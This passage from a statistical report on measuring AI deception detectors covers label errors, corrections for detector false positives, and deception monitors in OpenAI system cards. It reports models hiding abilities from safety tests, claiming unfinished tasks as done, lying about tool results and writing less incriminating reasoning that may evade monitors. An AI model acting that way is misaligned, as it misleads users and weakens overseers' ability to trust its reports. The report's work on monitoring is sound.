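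Label errors can also make a good detector look useless after reweighting. Harm-Pressure Choice counts a wrong multiple-choice answer as a lie if the model answers correctly when the question seems harmless. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key on the examples from Llama 3.3 70B. The checker disagreed with 13% of the labels on honest answers and 34% of those on lies. The checker also makes mistakes, and a wrong answer key doesn't prove that a model was honest or dishonest.

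As an extreme case, suppose that every disputed label is wrong. A perfect detector would then appear to have a recall of 66% and a false positive rate of 13%. Reweighting those rates to 2% prevalence would give it a predicted precision of only 9%. Most of this error would come from lies mislabelled as truthful, because reweighting gives each message labelled truthful such a large weight.

### The shortage of strategic lies

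Developers worry most about strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. For example, a model might hide its abilities from a safety test so that its developer will release it. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack the reliable examples they need to test a detector for strategic deception, because a false statement alone doesn't show why a model made it.

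Smith and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators with its body, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the other players will believe, and would play differently if those players believed something else. Smith and colleagues think many test lies are closer to the opossum's behaviour. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned a reflex without trying to make Alice believe anything. The same doubt applies to the triggers in Liars' Bench. Liars' Bench tested the models on triggers that weren't in the training data, but Cooney and colleagues reply that those triggers were similar enough to the training ones for a reflex to explain the results.

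Another example comes from an early version of the harm-pressure questions in Liars' Bench. The user asks for a single letter and says that a correct answer will help build a biological weapon. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose, which makes it unlikely that the answer was meant to fool the user. Kretschmar and colleagues have since revised the prompts, and other models may behave differently.

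Smith and colleagues consider several ways round the problem:

- Researchers can look for statements that a model believes are false, as Liars' Bench does. This avoids having to prove intent, but they still have to establish what the model believes.
- They can label a response as deceptive if the model writes down a plan to deceive. Current models usually need written reasoning for complicated deception, so this works fairly well for now. But a model that deceives without writing down a plan would get an honest label, and a detector that caught it would appear to raise a false alarm.
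- They can fine-tune a model to hold a known belief and conceal it, but they then have to check that the model really holds the belief.

Cooney and colleagues accept much of this argument, which is why they looked for the hidden belief in their models' reasoning and in new tasks. They add that proving what a model believes is itself a kind of lie detection, so researchers can only use lies that some method can detect. As in the hospital study of clearly ill patients, recall measured on these lies may well overstate recall on lies that nobody can prove.

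Polygraph researchers had the same difficulty. The National Research Council found that in field studies they struggled to establish who was lying, and that the people in mock-crime experiments had far less to lose than real suspects.

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether detectors trained on simpler lies work on strategic ones. They don't claim that such detectors will fail. Detectors may still be useful in the meantime as one of several ways to find misbehaviour. Cooney and colleagues consider this plausible, though they think current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. An evaluator who has no examples of strategic deception should report recall for it as unknown rather than substitute the average recall for other lies.

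### What to measure and report

The false positive rate should come from a large random sample of the messages that the detector will read. A standard set of chat replies is a poor substitute if the real traffic includes a lot of fiction, sales talk or negotiation. Reviewers should read the flagged messages in the sample, since some may be lies rather than false positives. If the detector flags 200 of 20,000 truthful messages, the rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9% to 1.15%.

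Evaluators need to measure recall separately for each kind of lie, including some that the developer left out of training. Average recall across all kinds describes real traffic only if the kinds occur in the same proportions there as in the test, which evaluators rarely know. They should measure each recall at the same threshold as the false positive rate, and the report should describe the rule used to assign the labels.

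The evaluator can then give precision for a range of prevalences. In this invented example, the false positive rate is 1% and each row shows the precision if every lie were of that kind:

| Kind of lie | Recall | 5% lies | 2% lies | 0.5% lies | 0.1% lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denying a known fact | 80% | 81% | 62% | 29% | 7% |
| Agreeing with a user's mistake | 50% | 72% | 51% | 20% | 5% |
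| Hiding an ability | 20% | 51% | 29% | 9% | 2% |
| Strategic deception | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

For any mixture of the first three kinds, precision falls between the highest and lowest values in the column. At 0.1% prevalence, precision is below 10% even for the easiest lies, so reducing false alarms would matter more there than finding better examples of lies.

If a whole set of real messages has already been labelled, an evaluator can run an expensive detector on only some of them. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* reports that results averaged over 100 simulated samples from a patient group of known size were close to those for the whole group. For the Diplomacy test games, an evaluator could use all 207 lies and a random 400 of the 2,268 truthful messages, giving each of the 400 a weight of 5.67 (2,268/400). If the lies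 and truths come from separate sources, there are no such weights, so the evaluator has to get the prevalence of lies from elsewhere.

Once the detector is running, reviewers can compare the predicted precision with the share of flags that turn out to be right. If the operator expected 2% lies and only 5% of the flags are correct, even the lowest prediction in that column (29%) was much too high. Lies may be rarer than expected, or the detector may be missing more of them or raising more false alarms. Rerunning it on a new sample of truthful messages would test whether it is raising more false alarms. Reviewers would have to look for lies among the messages it didn't flag to tell the other two explanations apart.

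## Estimating how often lies occur from a fallible detector

Usually nobody has counted the lies in real traffic, so developers often report the share of messages that a detector flagged. That share can be several times higher or lower than the true prevalence of lies. An evaluator who knows the detector's recall and false positive rate can correct it, but when lies are rare, a small error in the false positive rate can make the corrected estimate badly wrong.

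### Why the flagged share is not the prevalence

The detector used throughout has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, so it flags 585 of 10,000 messages when 100 of them are lies. The flagged share is 5.85%, nearly six times the prevalence, because false alarms far outnumber missed lies. The flagged share also changes little with prevalence. If the number of lies doubled to 200, it would rise only to 6.7%, and if there were no lies, it would still be 5%.

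The two shares match only when false alarms and missed lies are equally numerous, which for this detector happens when a third of messages are lies. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that any imperfect judge has such a crossing point, and that its raw count is too high when the true share is below that point and too low when it is above. They study LLM judges, language models that grade other models' answers as correct or incorrect, but the arithmetic is the same for lies.

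### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Let q be the flagged share, p the prevalence, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Flags come from lies and from truthful messages, so

q = p × r + (1 − p) × f = f + p × (r − f).

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (r − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for LLM judges. In the example, the correction gives (5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 1%.

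That answer is exact only because the example's error rates are exact. If an evaluator had estimated the false positive rate at 4%, the corrected prevalence would be 2.2%, and an estimate of 6% would give −0.2%. The corrected prevalence is negative whenever the flagged share is below the estimated false positive rate, and above 100% whenever the flagged share is above the estimated recall. Programs often replace a negative result with zero, but a negative result means either that there were too few lies to stand out from the false alarms or that the false positive rate was lower on this traffic than in the test, so the zero doesn't show that nobody lied.

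The correction also fails if recall and the false positive rate are nearly equal, because it divides by the difference between them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) requires recall to be the higher of the two. This condition holds for the Gemini judge that flagged almost everyone, but its recall is only 5.3 points above its false positive rate. A one-point error in the share it flags would move the corrected prevalence by 19 points.

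### The deception monitor in the GPT-5 system card

OpenAI used a monitor to estimate how often two of its models deceive users. The monitor reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A response counts as deceptive if it misrepresents that reasoning or the actions the model took, for example by claiming to have finished a task it hadn't. In conversations representative of real use, the monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from the older model, o3, and about 2.1% from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5.

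OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84%, using "an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations". It doesn't report how many of those conversations were deceptive or which model they came from. The correction needs a false positive rate, which can be calculated from precision and recall only if the prevalence in the test set is known, so the next table gives results for four possible prevalences. OpenAI didn't publish these corrected rates. They are calculated here on the assumption that the monitor had the same recall and false positive rate on the test set and on both models' traffic.

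| Assumed test set | False positive rate | o3, corrected | GPT-5, corrected | Precision on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of GPT-5's traffic | 0.41% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 81% |
| Sample of o3's traffic | 0.96% | 4.6% | 1.4% | 55% |
| 8% deceptive | 1.7% | 3.8% | 0.5% | 19% |
| 50% deceptive | 20% | −23% | −27% | impossible |

OpenAI measured a precision of 81%, but if the test set was a sample of o3's traffic, nearly half of the flags on GPT-5 were wrong. Precision was lower on GPT-5 because it deceived less often than o3.

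The last row can't be right if the monitor's error rates on the test set also hold for the responses it screened. A monitor with a false positive rate of 20% would flag about a fifth of responses even if none were deceptive, and this one flagged less than 5%. Any test set with more than about 10% deceptive conversations would imply a false positive rate above 2.1%, the total share of GPT-5 responses flagged. Researchers validating a monitor usually want plenty of positive examples, so OpenAI's test set may well have contained more than 10%. If it did, the error rates differed between the two settings, perhaps because the honest conversations in the test set were harder to judge than ordinary ones. The published scores then can't be used to correct the flagged shares.

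The uncertainty also depends on the size of the dataset, which OpenAI doesn't give. If the 81% came from 100 flags on o3's traffic, the exact interval for precision would be 72% to 88%, and GPT-5's corrected rate could range from 0.8% to 1.8% before allowing for error in recall.

### Comparing two models with one calibration

The gap between the models is more certain than either rate. It is between 3.2 and 3.3 percentage points in each of the first three rows, because subtracting one corrected rate from the other removes the false positive rate from the numerator:

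p₁ − p₂ = (q₁ − q₂) / (r − f).

The ratio is much less certain. By these estimates, o3 deceived users between 2.6 and eight times as often as GPT-5.

Both figures assume that the monitor works equally well on the two models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly a comparison can go wrong when it doesn't. He had LLM judges grade answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. On biology questions, the difference between one judge's recall and its false positive rate was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. When an evaluator applies one set of error rates to both models, the correction magnifies any mismatch by dividing it by that small difference. One such comparison in the study favoured the wrong model with high confidence. In Fiedler's simulations, correcting with shared error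 rates could also give estimates further from the truth than the raw counts.

OpenAI's monitor is less exposed to this, since its recall is far above any plausible false positive rate. To explain the whole gap, the monitor would have to perform very differently on the two models. If the published scores describe o3 and the false positive rate is the same for both models, GPT-5 would be as deceptive as o3 only if the monitor's recall on GPT-5 were about 26% instead of 84%. If the scores describe GPT-5 and recall is the same for both, the false positive rate on o3 would have to be 3.2% instead of 0.4%. Neither seems likely. GPT-5 also did better in OpenAI's separate tests, responding deceptively to 17% of impossible coding tasks, compared with 47% for o3. GPT-5 therefore probably did deceive users less often, though it's unclear by what factor.

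Fiedler recommends measuring the detector's error rates separately for each model and publishing the difference with an interval. Using the same error rates for different models requires an interval that includes zero, but he warns that this isn't enough.

### Forecasting rates per 100,000 responses

OpenAI has since tried to measure much rarer behaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take real conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next response. Automated graders built on GPT-5 Thinking label that response for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, and most of the other nine concern some form of deception. After the model's release, the researchers run the same graders on its real traffic and compare the results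 with the forecast from the simulated responses. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

For GPT-5.4, they fixed the final forecasts after release but before anyone on the team had looked at the production results. These are the rates per 100,000 responses for seven of the categories:

| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
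|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting facts its reasoning indicates are false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have completed a task when it hasn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Using a browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
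| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

The forecasts predicted the large rise in lying about tools but missed the rise in fake searches by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Across the three releases they forecast, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 84% of cases where a rate changed by at least half. But for GPT-5.4 as a whole, it was no more accurate than assuming GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same. The method was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

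An outside researcher can try something similar with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private traffic.

In these comparisons, the forecast and the measured rate both depend on the same grader. Williams and colleagues state that the reported rates come from fixed procedures "which have been validated but may be imperfect", and they don't correct the rates or publish the graders' error rates. A match between the forecast and the measured rate is therefore no evidence that either is close to the true rate.

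Suppose that ten responses in 100,000 are deceptive and that a grader has a specificity of 99.9%, which would be excellent in most settings. The grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 99,990 responses, or about 100. With a recall of 90%, it also flags nine of the ten deceptive ones. The reported rate is therefore about 109 per 100,000, and precision is only 8%. If the next model deceived users twice as often, the reported rate would rise only to about 118. A forecast of 118 would match the reported rate, even though about 100 of those cases were false.

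The published rates show that some of the graders are better than this. If a grader catches a reasonable share of the lies, its false positive rate can't be much higher than the share of responses it flags. The grader that found 8.3 claims of background work per 100,000 responses must therefore have a specificity above 99.99% on that traffic. But even a specificity of 99.995% would produce five false cases per 100,000, more than half of those it found. For presenting false facts, a specificity of 99.9% would make about 100 of the 322 cases reported per 100,000 false, and 99.7% would make nearly all of them false.

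### Error rates in later system cards

OpenAI's system cards began to include these estimates in 2026, but they give little information about the graders' errors. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), for example, charts rates for several kinds of deception on representative prompts without giving the graders' recall or false positive rates alongside them.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) does the same. The graders found more fabricated facts from GPT-5.5 than from GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspects that its process for removing personal details from conversations caused false positives, and that these may have affected the two models differently. If so, subtracting one rate from the other doesn't cancel the false positives.

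The GPT-5.5 card does give recall for a separate monitor, which looks for misbehaviour by coding agents. Its recall was 97.6% on 21 real transcripts of serious misbehaviour, each classified ten times. Repeating the runs doesn't add independent examples, and even a monitor that caught all 21 could have a true recall as low as 84%. The recall also can't be used to correct a flagged share without a false positive rate.

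OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts rates of harmful content, such as 8.6 harassing responses per 100,000. OpenAI warns that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. It reports a median error of a factor of 1.2, but that figure comes from comparing simulated with real GPT-5.5 traffic and doesn't include the graders' errors.

Recall may also change from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to write incriminating information in its chain of thought. If that had halved the monitor's recall, correct flags would have halved even if Astra misbehaved just as often. OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to, so recall on ordinary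 tasks may have fallen much less. Measuring recall separately for each model would help show whether Astra misbehaved less or the monitor missed more.

### How uncertainty in the error rates widens the interval

An interval for the corrected prevalence has to allow for chance errors in the flagged share, the false positive rate and the recall. Suppose a detector reads n messages, and human labels supply m₀ truthful messages and m₁ lies for measuring its error rates. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance, which in this report's notation is

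[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² × r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)².

The square root is the standard error. When lies are rare, p² is tiny, so error in the recall hardly matters, while (1 − p)² is close to one, so error in the false positive rate counts almost in full. The table applies the formula to the usual detector, run on 100,000 messages of which 1% are lies, with 200 lies for measuring recall:

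| Truthful messages used to measure the false positive rate | 95% interval for prevalence |
|---|---|
| 500 | below 0% to 3.2% |
| 2,000 | below 0% to 2.1% |
| 20,000 | 0.6% to 1.4% |
| Rate known exactly | 0.8% to 1.2% |

Running the detector on more messages barely narrows the interval. With 2,000 truthful messages, the interval is 1% plus or minus 1.13 points. Running the detector on ten million messages instead of 100,000 would shrink the margin only to 1.11 points. Lee and colleagues adjust the formula slightly for small samples and cut the interval off at 0% and 100%.

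They also recommend dividing human labels unequally between the two groups. For this detector, the variance is lowest with about 72 truthful messages for every lie. Their shortcut for choosing the split gives only 11, because it assumes a nearly perfect detector, which would flag a share of messages close to the prevalence of lies.

Another way to calculate the interval is to simulate the errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had GPT-5.4 decide whether pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with human labels, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To correct its results on 65,704 pairs, the researchers repeated these steps 10,000 times:

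1. Resample whole papers and calculate the share of pairs that GPT-5.4 called similar.
2. Draw a new recall and specificity at random from binomial distributions based on the 164 pairs.
3. Apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to those three numbers.

The interval is the middle 95% of the results. The second step fails if the detector made no false alarms in the test, because every draw then gives a false positive rate of zero. Adding a pseudo-count to each cell, as Bowyer and colleagues do for F1, avoids this.

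### Combining human and machine labels

People who can label messages well enough to test a detector could also label a random sample and estimate the prevalence from that. Lee and colleagues compared estimates from human labels alone with estimates that also used an LLM judge, testing seven judges on human votes about chatbot answers. For the same number of human labels, none of the judges gave a more precise estimate than the human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark.

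A detector has a much harder time beating human labels alone when lies are rare. At a prevalence of 1% and a recall of 90%, its false positive rate would have to be below about 0.7% to meet the condition for beating them, even if it could read an unlimited number of messages.

Prediction-powered inference uses both kinds of label on a random sample. People label the sample, the detector labels both the sample and all the traffic, and the estimate is

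human rate in sample + λ × (flagged share in traffic − flagged share in sample).

If the sample has a smaller share of flagged messages than the traffic, it probably has too few lies as well, and the second term corrects for that. PPI++, a refined version that Fiedler tested, sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. A useless detector gets a λ near zero, which leaves the human rate almost unchanged. With the best λ, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of the Matthews correlation between flags and human labels. That correlation is 0.36 for this detector at 1% prevalence, so the reduction is only 13%.

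A different approach is to have people read a random sample of the flags. Flagged lies make up q × precision of all messages, and also p × r, so

p = q × precision / r.

This needs no false positive rate from a test set, because reviewers measure precision on the traffic itself. The table compares the approaches for the same detector at 1% prevalence:

| What people label | Method | Margin of error, in points |
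|---|---|---|
| 2,000 truthful messages and 200 lies in a test set | Rogan–Gladen | ± 1.13 |
| 2,200 random messages | human labels alone | ± 0.42 |
| 2,200 random messages | PPI++ | ± 0.39 |
| 500 flags, and 200 lies in a test set | precision and recall | ± 0.21 |

Checking only the flagged items gives the narrowest interval with the fewest labels, but the estimate is accurate only if recall on the test lies matches recall on real ones. If the detector catches 90% of test lies but only 45% of real ones, the true prevalence is twice the estimate, and the interval doesn't account for this error. A random sample that people label correctly doesn't depend on the detector's recall, so it is a useful check even if it is too small to give a precise estimate.

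The methods also differ in whether they allow the human-labelled set to have a different share of lies from the traffic. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction does, as long as the error rates stay the same, while several alternatives don't. Suppose an evaluator labels a set with equal numbers of lies and truths, then applies each method to traffic in which 1% of messages are lies:

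| Method | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| Flagged share, uncorrected | 5.9% |
| Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 | 8.4% |
| Lie rates among flagged and unflagged test messages, applied to the traffic | 14.5% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.0% |

The second and third methods give worse estimates here than no correction. The third is inaccurate because lies make up 95% of flagged messages in the test set but 15% in the traffic, and 9.5% of unflagged messages in the test set but 0.1% in the traffic. An evaluator should therefore use the Rogan–Gladen correction when the labels come from a test set built to contain many lies, and prediction-powered inference when they come from a random sample of the traffic.
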